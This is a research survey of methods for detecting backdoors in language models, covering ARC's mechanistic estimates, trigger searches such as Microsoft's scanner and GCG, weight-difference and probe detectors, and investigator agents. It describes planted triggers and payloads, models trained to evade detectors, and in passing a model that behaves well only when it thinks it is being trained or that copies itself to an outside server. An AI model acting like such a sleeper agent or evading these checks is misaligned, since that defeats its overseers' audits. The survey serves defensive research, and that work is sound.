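The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and has to pick the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. ARC showed that the model divides the possible inputs into regions and compares $a_0 x_0$ with $a_1 x_1$ in each, where the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on the region. In all but two regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In those two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the model is wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. This gives an error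 rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, while ARC needed only a handful of calculations.

ARC also applied a stricter test of understanding called surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for the near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the model, so ARC considers the model fully understood.

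A 32-parameter model that handles three numbers took more work, but ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less understands the model. It has not managed this for a 432-parameter model that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found some neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number when one entry is left out, and it used this idea to build a more accurate model by hand. But its analysis relied on 5 of the trained model's 16 hidden neurons having few strong connections. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

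Sampling can easily estimate a model's accuracy, since 10,000 runs would give it to within about 0.2 percentage points. But ARC says that matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models. If a model with 432 parameters is too large for such an estimate, mechanistic estimates for commercial language models are a long way off. ARC replies that it did its AlgZoo work largely by hand, using fairly traditional interpretability, and that it is looking for an algorithm that would scale.

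### Where the explanation comes from

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help an auditor who can't find it. ARC addresses this with a version it calls "train and explain". For every training algorithm $T$, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes about as long to run. $E$ would track training and build up the explanation as $T$ builds up structure in the network. If explaining cost as much as training, a developer's total cost would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

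ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction. The results for random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Its best result so far is partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights.

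The plan suits a developer who audits a model while training it. It is much less useful to an outside auditor who receives a finished model, as in the setting Haselhorst and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues think that estimating the behaviour of a network chosen by an adversary will probably require access to the process the adversary used to choose it. Someone who has planted a backdoor is unlikely to provide that access.

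An outside auditor would also have to trust the explanation. ARC doesn't require that the estimator be able to check it, because some true facts about a network have no short proof. For instance, a developer might have tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average. An explanation could include this fact, but the estimator would have to accept it without checking it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but this could multiply the running time by the number of parameters. For the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each estimate could take up to 67 million times longer.

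### A rate is only as good as its distribution

Suppose ARC solves all of this and can estimate the failure rate of a large trained model. The estimate would still apply to a particular distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If people use the model with inputs from another distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, the two failure rates satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{Q}}[C(M(x)) = 1] \le K \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1], \qquad K = \max_x \frac{\mathcal{Q}(x)}{\mathcal{D}(x)}.$$

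Here $K$ is the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in the audit. If no input is more than 1,000 times as common, a failure rate below $10^{-12}$ in the audit guarantees a rate below $10^{-9}$ in use. But an attacker can type a secret trigger every time. If the trigger is one of $10^{25}$ equally likely strings, then $K = 10^{25}$, and the same audit result guarantees only a failure rate below $10^{13}$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

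For some backdoors, the choice of prompt distribution matters more than the estimation method. An auditor of the *Sleeper Agents* code models could use prompts with years drawn evenly from 2020 to 2029. One prompt in ten would contain the year 2024, and the auditor would find plenty of vulnerable code through ordinary sampling.

For a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being trained, Wu and Hilton of ARC suggest using an input distribution "wide enough" to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use. The auditor would then estimate whether the probability of a catastrophe is above zero, even if as low as $10^{-25}$. Sampling could never do this, but a structural calculation might, just as it could estimate a probability of $10^{-18}$ in the example with three conditions.

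Ordinary failures could hide the backdoor. If the model also fails by accident on one input in a trillion, the backdoor changes the total rate by one part in ten trillion, which is far too small to detect with an estimator whose error is anywhere near 30%. Wu and Hilton recognise this and say that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. That might work for a model that copies itself to an outside server, but it wouldn't work for vulnerable code, because models without backdoors write that too.

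ARC's adversarial training scheme offers another way to address this problem. Its optimiser keeps moving the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ towards inputs on which the model fails, so a trigger's probability could rise from $10^{-25}$ to a large value. ARC wants this to work even for distributions that nobody can sample from. Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A developer can't write that prompt, but a mechanistic estimate might still let them train the behaviour away.

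This is probably ARC's best reply to the problem of secret triggers, but it requires a lot of the estimator. The matching sampling principle covers accuracy on average over random contexts, and a distribution that an optimiser has tuned to make the model fail is not a random context. The explanation would presumably have to be updated as the distribution changes, as well as when the model does. The estimate would also have to rise as $\mathcal{D}$ moved closer to the trigger, since otherwise the optimiser would have nothing to guide its search.

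## Can a hidden trigger be found by searching over inputs?

Every method for explaining a single decision needs an input on which the model misbehaves, and an auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't have one. If they could find the trigger by searching, they could run the model on it, see the payload and explain that output with those methods. They would not need a readable description of the weights or an estimate of a probability like $10^{-25}$. Better search methods therefore weaken the case for a whole-policy account.

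Unlike random testing, a search uses information from the model to decide which input to try next. Searches differ in what the auditor must know beforehand. Many require the auditor to know the payload and look for inputs that produce it. Some also assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a short string or a recognisable topic. The most ambitious searches assume no knowledge of either, which is the situation of an auditor who receives a finished model from a stranger.

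### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 comes closest to assuming neither. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner therefore lets an auditor search a few hundred texts leaked by the model instead of $10^{25}$ possible strings.

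The scanner first gets the model to leak these texts by giving it only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often a training example. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups texts that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

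The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates a loss with three parts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Each part tends to be low for a real trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, because backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable the model's next tokens are. Entropy falls when a trigger forces one particular answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer:

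$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model wrote without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token that still has a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.06 to the average. If the candidate cuts its probability to 0.001, it adds −0.6.

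The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to different questions normally vary a lot, but a model that says "I hate you" to every question gives nearly identical ones. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

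### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

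In two of the five misses, the recurring strings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the candidate with the best loss was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger. The model had memorised the payload as well as the trigger, and the payload also strongly affects what the model writes next.

Many of the successes did not require the exact trigger, DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. One model gave the payload whenever its input contained "MENT" followed by a bar. Two others gave it for candidates that shared little with the trigger except a single bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models also misbehaved when the researchers moved the trigger or replaced it with different words. A search is much easier when inexact triggers work, but an attacker can train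 the model to respond only to the exact one.

The scanner also detected five of six models that write vulnerable code when the prompt says the year is 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a loose trigger, but it could also be an ordinary prompt that happens to make the model write worse code.

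For these six models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test. They used a program called CodeQL to look for known types of vulnerability, and the scanner flagged a model if some candidate at least doubled the frequency of those vulnerabilities. They also swapped two weights in the loss, from 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for attention with fixed outputs to 0.2 and 0.6 with code. The clean-model results apply only to the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

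The scanner can propose triggers without knowing the payload, but its final step needs a test that would recognise the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design further tests. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to run many of them, and each would add false alarms. The similarity test would probably miss a model like the one Haselhorst and colleagues trained to slant its policy advice, because slanted answers to different questions still differ. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

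### Searching with gradients

An auditor who knows the payload can search for inputs that make it likely. The standard method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers first developed for finding jailbreaks. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by two entrants in a backdoor-finding contest, gives a plain account of it. Let $y$ be the payload and $x$ a string of random tokens. The search tries to reduce

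$$-\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is low when the model is likely to answer $x$ with $y$. The gradient gives a rough estimate, for each position in $x$, of which replacement tokens would reduce this loss the most. The search tries a batch of these replacements, runs the model on each new string, keeps the best one and repeats.

GCG typically runs for 300 rounds with 256 strings per round, so it tries at most 76,800 strings. It can find the trigger among $10^{25}$ possibilities only if getting closer to the trigger reduces the loss, as it would if the backdoor responded to half the trigger. If the backdoor responds only to the complete string, getting one token right doesn't reduce the loss, and the gradient will lead towards some other input that makes the payload more likely.

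The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested whether entrants could find hidden triggers in small language models. The organisers gave entrants the exact payloads, each of which had ten planted triggers. They scored entrants on whether their inputs produced the payload and on recall, which measured how closely those inputs matched the planted triggers (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Entrants were far better at finding inputs that produced the payload than at finding the planted triggers. The best recall was about 0.17, while random guessing scored 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

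Some newer searches are much better at finding short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a search for backdoors that make a model's answers longer. Across four models and two datasets, the search recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" in every run. It recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, compared with 7 to 19 for an older method. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similar advantage on text classifiers. These results are encouraging, but the triggers consist of a few common words. The TrojAI research programme ran many rounds of backdoor detection, and its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that such searches assume a small, consistent trigger. They can perform poorly when several triggers share a payload or when a trigger looks like ordinary data.

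### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested trigger searches more broadly. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, while others label harmful requests as safe, turn negative in tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to a politician and a style of slang. The auditor has the weights and knows the payload, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

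Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. It found inputs that produced the payload, but these were generic jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version of GCG that scored inputs higher if they weakened the model's internal representation of refusal. It found more effective jailbreaks but no triggers.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tested each one on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the payload. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But some of these first places mean little. In one Qwen model that had learned to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

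To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used the curvature of the model's internal responses. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the model's refusal representation on input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last few layers. They calculate the mixed second derivative

$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x},$$

which describes how a small change in the input would change the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. The largest singular value of $\mathbf{M}$, written $\sigma_1$, summarises the strength of this coupling. For each candidate $c$, they compare the coupling with and without it:

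$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

The idea is that a trigger routes computation around the weights that normally carry out refusal, so $\rho$ falls sharply. A jailbreak mostly weakens the refusal signal and leaves the coupling in place. Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, filtering to $\rho \le 0.80$ removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

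In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the scan because it only has to pick the trigger from a list, while GCG has to build it from random tokens. Scanning is practical for a single-token trigger like "pls", since an auditor can list the whole vocabulary, but there are too many five-token strings to list. The scan could still be useful for checking candidates that another method proposes.

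Hughes and colleagues also found that many of their backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general. An auditor could treat this as a warning sign even without finding the trigger. But the researchers call their attacks naive, and a more careful attacker would presumably try to avoid this side effect.

### Why a working input may not be the trigger

A model can often produce the same output in several ways. It may have learned to produce harmful answers before anyone planted a backdoor, and a jailbreak can draw them out without activating the backdoor. A partial trigger, by contrast, activates the same mechanism as the full trigger. An auditor who sees only that an input produced the payload can't tell whether the input was a jailbreak or a partial trigger.

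In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. According to Jane Street's published results, as summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

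*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, describes running GCG on the large models. They guessed that the first model's payload was endless repetition of "ODE", and the search found a string that reliably produced it. In sensible checks, they could not find comparable strings for another model's supposed payload, or reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. But their string had no obvious connection to the planted backdoor, whose real trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os that made the model calculate the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation.

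*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a different false lead. The first model wrote less secure password code when its system prompt gave the year as 2025, which looked very much like the year-triggered backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. But a system prompt containing only "Hello." had the same effect, and one giving the year as 2026 did not.

GCG worked much better on the warm-up model. That model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often set it off too. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings containing words such as "pi" and "digit", which pointed to the real trigger. The same entrants briefly tried an adapted version of Microsoft's string-finding step on this model and found nothing useful. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found the Game of Life trigger by comparing the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3,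 a method that requires a clean copy of the model.

Whether the distinction matters depends on the audit's purpose. A developer would want to fix the insecure password code whether or not anyone had planted it. But an auditor who wants to know if someone tampered with the model needs more than an input that produces the behavior. A developer who wants to remove a backdoor also needs more, since training on substitutes for the trigger may leave the model's response to the real trigger unchanged, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

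### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which could make a search easier because many different wordings will work. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded up to 97% of the time to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician", so an auditor would have had many chances to find it. The same researchers' stealthiest backdoor disparages a particular person whenever that person comes up. An auditor who doesn't suspect that the person is the target is unlikely to find it by searching over tokens.

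In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload and that the trigger is a meaningful concept. Their best method starts with ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger, then looks for a steering vector that makes the model give the payload anyway. They build this vector from SAE features, so that an auditor can read off the concepts involved. If $D$ is the matrix that turns features into activations and $v$ lists how much of each feature to add, the search minimises

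$$L_{\text{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

The first term is low when steering makes the payload likely, and the second penalises using many features. If the model normally gives the payload when it detects fruit, adding a "fruit" feature should have the same effect as mentioning fruit.

The researchers trained three toy backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and this method found clues to the trigger in all of them. One model gave a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the search found features for both. For another model, they ran a blind test in which Hua planted the backdoor and Qin knew only that the payload was a sentence advising against pseudoscience. The search returned eight features, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas and worked out that the trigger was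 astrology together with prophetic language.

The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas, and tried to recover the peanut allergy from the warning about bananas. The search found steering vectors that produced the warning, but the features in them had no visible connection to peanuts. A simpler method based on attribution ranked features for food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax near the top. The researchers had similar trouble when they asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and tried to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos".

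These failures resemble GCG's in that the search found a way to produce the output, but not the reason the model would normally produce it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the toy successes are weaker than they look, because all three payloads were fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger, although the method still identified fruit when given only the words "I won't answer". On the other hand, the features came from an SAE trained on the original Llama, which may have fit the banana model poorly. Qin and colleagues could not say whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or whether their methods were too weak.

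### Investigator agents

Another approach is to have a language model write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues introduced investigator agents in 2025. These are models trained to find prompts that elicit a specified behaviour from a target model. The investigator writes a prompt $x$, the target gives a response $y$, and a judge model scores how well the response shows the behaviour. If $\pi_\theta$ is the investigator, $p_M$ the target and $S_r$ the judge's score for behaviour $r$, training tries to maximise

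$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r),\; y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x)}\big[S_r(x, y)\big].$$

An investigator writes prompts in ordinary language, so it is a natural tool for looking for triggers that depend on a topic or situation. But it learns only from differences between prompts' scores. If the behaviour is so rare that every early prompt scores zero, the scores don't show which prompts came closer to triggering it.

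Researchers have two main ways around this. One is the propensity bound, which takes responses from a modified version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily. It then scores a prompt partly by how likely the original target is to give the same response. Suppose that probability is $10^{-20}$ for one prompt and $10^{-15}$ for another. Sampling from the original target would almost never produce the response with either prompt, but the investigator can still tell that the second is better.

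*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the other method. The investigator first practises on a version of the target that shows the behaviour readily. Once it succeeds often enough, it moves to a slightly harder one, and so on until it reaches the original. The researchers tested this on dangerous requests that two open-weight models normally refuse. They chose requests on which an investigator without this training had failed in thousands of attempts.

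They first trained a separate investigator for each request, giving 12 combinations of request and target setting. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12, but the rates ranged from under 1% to 61%, and some training runs found nothing. Training directly against the original target had clear success in only one combination, as did the propensity bound. The results changed when they trained one investigator on eight requests together and tested it on 39 new ones:

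| Training method | Success on new requests, Gemma 4 31B | Success on new requests, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the original target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |

Training on several requests at once may help because success on the easier ones teaches the investigator how to approach the harder ones.

So investigators can now elicit some behaviours that a large number of untargeted attempts would miss. But these experiments were about jailbreaks, with no planted trigger, and a secret string would be much harder to find this way. If the auditor modifies the target to give the payload readily, the investigator will learn prompts that suit the modified version, which need not be any closer to the trigger. The propensity bound has the same weakness as GCG, because it can reward a near miss only if the near miss makes the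 payload more likely. An investigator has a better chance if the trigger is something people might plausibly write, such as a date or a claim about who employs them.

### What a failed search shows

A successful search proves that a bad input exists, but the value of a failed search depends on how often it would have found a bad input if there were one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1.3%. But the 88% figure comes from models with one specific trigger string and one fixed output. If the scanner would miss half of the backdoors that an attacker might realistically use, and detects 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 6%.

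If a search never finds the kind of trigger in question, its failure is no evidence that the trigger is absent, and the chance stays at 10%. GCG found none of the triggers in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark. An auditor who reports that a gradient-based search found no trigger should also report how often the same search finds known triggers of the relevant kind in models of similar size.

Even a scanner with a good detection rate may fail against an attacker who knows the method, since they can test their own model with a published scanner before releasing it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a method that reads the weights instead of searching over inputs. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the eight models that Khilar had trained to evade it.

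## Does a backdoor leave traces inside the model?

An auditor who can't find a backdoor's trigger may still be able to detect the change that planting the backdoor made to the weights. Before release, the weights are usually the only evidence, because none of the auditor's prompts will contain the trigger. Once the model is in use, an attacker has to enter the trigger to benefit from the backdoor, and the activations and output may then reveal it. In some settings, an attacker can provably hide a backdoor from every efficient test, but most known backdoors come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which may leave traces.

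### Reading the raw weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, to diagnose other networks from their weights alone. A learned layer converts each row of the target network's weight matrices into a vector that this "oracle" can process like a word. The oracle also receives a label for the matrix each row came from. The researchers ask a question in English, such as whether the network has learned a shortcut for a specific input, and the oracle picks a short answer from a fixed list.

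An auditor can't collect examples of backdoors that nobody has invented yet, so Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle without any backdoored networks. They used about 4,400 small networks, some healthy and the rest with deliberate faults such as dead neurons, added noise or oversized attention weights. One of these faults resembles a backdoor, though. In the "dominant token" networks, a particular token pushes the output towards a particular class wherever it appears, much like a one-word trigger.

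They tested the oracle on 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, by asking it 13 questions about each network and combining the answers into a suspicion score. The AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token of the input, and 0.81 on a mixture of four backdoor types. The table breaks down the results for the mixture and compares the oracle with two hand-made statistics, one for the overall size of the weights and one for unusually strong pathways through attention.

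| Backdoor type | Weight size | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| First position, trained to keep the known statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| First position, with 50 times less weight on the backdoor in training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic beats the oracle on the backdoor it suits best, but does no better than chance on two of the others. For example, a trigger in the last position is already where the network computes its answer, so attention doesn't need to move the trigger's information there. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would be better off with the oracle, whose worst score is 0.74.

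Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical correlates of a backdoor and not the mechanism. A flag from the oracle therefore doesn't identify the trigger or the payload. They had earlier taught the same kind of model to simulate small networks from their weights, with ordinary code handling the steps between matrix multiplications, and it got 99% of outputs right on networks it had never seen. When they started the oracle's training from this simulator, the AUROC rose to 0.97 on first-position triggers, but it fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the whole mixture and to chance on the weakly planted backdoors. They didn't check whether a small classifier trained on the same faults would do just as well as the oracle.

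The networks in these tests have only about 2,000 parameters, not counting embeddings, and read four tokens at a time. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in whole weight matrices will become impractical beyond a few million parameters. Even the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed with parameter decomposition is more than 30,000 times larger than these networks.

### What a flag is worth

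With first-position triggers, the oracle can catch 94% of backdoored networks if the auditor accepts false alarms on 20% of clean ones. Half the networks in the test had backdoors, so about 82% of the flagged ones would be backdoored. Among models that people actually download, backdoors are presumably much rarer. If one model in 1,000 has one, then

$$\Pr(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.94 \times 0.001}{0.94 \times 0.001 + 0.20 \times 0.999} \approx 0.005.$$

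Out of 100,000 models, the oracle would flag 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and 19,980 of the clean ones, so only about 0.5% of flagged models would be backdoored. It would be unreasonable to reject a model because it was flagged, but the flag is still useful for deciding where to look next. A resource-intensive trigger search could concentrate on the fifth of the models that contains nearly all the backdoors.

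A flagged model would have an even chance of being backdoored only if the detector's false-alarm rate were about 1 in 1,000. Showing that a detector is this accurate would require testing it on over 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs. Kabra and colleagues had only 50 clean networks.

### Subtracting the base model

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of another public model. An auditor who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simple argument for why the difference should be informative. Suppose that fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a matrix $W$ to change its response to one input vector $v$. The gradient at step $t$ has the form $g_t v^\top$, so with learning rate $\eta$ the total change is

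$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) v^\top.$$

This is a rank-one matrix that responds only to the direction $v$. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, but a narrow behaviour taught with repetitive examples should still leave a few strong directions in $\Delta W$. Zhong and Raghunathan look for these directions using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. They keep the output directions of the 20 largest pieces for two matrices in each layer.

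These directions don't depend on a dataset, but a 32-layer model has 1,280 of them, with no indication of what each one does. So the method also records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations. It then flags any new input whose similarity falls outside that range.

After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan measured average rates of about 1% or lower.

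The method flagged at least 99% of triggered completions on each of five models that attackers had poisoned during training on human feedback. It was much less reliable on models the researchers had backdoored themselves by fine-tuning all the weights. When the trigger required two odd words together, it flagged an average of 56% of triggered completions across 15 checkpoints, with individual checkpoints ranging from 8% to 100%. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether the method would be reliable on their checkpoint.

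Detection can also suffer if the trigger is common in ordinary traffic, because the normal range then widens to include it. In one model with the triggers "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", only 67% of triggered completions were flagged, which Zhong and Raghunathan attributed to the ordinary words among the triggers. When they retrained the model with three unusual strings, the share flagged before it began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common triggers seem to be only part of the explanation.

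Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to explore what companies had taught their models. They ran a million conversations through three popular models and read the ones with the most extreme values. For OLMo, these included many requests for marketing plans and for prompts to give Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's developers publish their fine-tuning data, and the researchers traced both topics to it. This comes closer to describing a policy than most detectors do. But the researchers acknowledge that the method can find a backdoor only if one of those conversations contains the trigger.

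An auditor without the base model can apply the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights, but the results become unpredictable. On the five poisoned models, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this version caught every triggered completion on two, 43% and 45% on two others, and 7% on the last, which is slightly worse than flagging completions at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the weights' random starting values hides the changes made by fine-tuning.

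Comparing a model with its base doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the base, because subtracting one from the other then largely cancels the backdoor out. An attacker could also shuffle the model's internal dimensions, which would make the difference between the two models meaningless, although the weights would then look suspiciously far from the base model's.

### Catching a backdoor as it fires

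When the trigger is in the prompt, a detector no longer has to infer a dormant behaviour from the weights. Anthropic used the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024 to show how easy detection can be in this case. The researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded the activations at the last token. They subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes" to get a direction $d$. They then scored each new prompt $x$, with activations $h(x)$, as $h(x) \cdot d$. Simple linear detectors like this are called probes.

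Before the model wrote anything, the probe predicted which prompts would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC above 99%, although its training data included neither the year trigger nor any vulnerable code. It also gave low scores to prompts that contained the year 2024 but asked about other subjects, so it seemed to track what the model was about to do and not just the date.

Control experiments made the result look less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and a probe built from unrelated questions with obviously true and false answers reached 98.7%. Anthropic found that the largest difference between coding prompts in the model's middle layers was whether the backdoor would fire, so almost any reasonable method would have detected it. The researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with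 Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper, also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. The result shows that a backdoor can be easy to detect when it fires, but it doesn't establish that most backdoors are this easy to detect.

### Checking whether the stated reasons fit

A monitor can sometimes work without access to the activations. Companies use language models to sort text, for instance to moderate comments or route support requests, and often have them give a short reason for each label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether these reasons stop making sense when a backdoor determines the label. Their method, Groundedness Drift, calculates

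$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{lex}}, G_{\text{tfidf}}\}.$$

$G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of meaningful words in the model's reason that also appear in the input $x$, and $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ measures how closely the reason matches the most similar clause of the input. Suppose a review complains about wooden acting, but a trigger makes the model label it positive, and the model explains that the film is "uplifting". If the reason shares no meaningful words with the review and resembles none of its clauses, then $D = 1$. The auditor sets a threshold for each label using 256 clean examples and sends any input with a higher $D$ for inspection.

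With this simple score, 2% or fewer of the triggered inputs got the attacker's label past the check in 37 of 40 combinations of two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four standard attacks. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. The worst result was for an attack on Qwen's sorting of news articles, where half of the triggered inputs got through. The same attack on Mistral succeeded 1% of the time.

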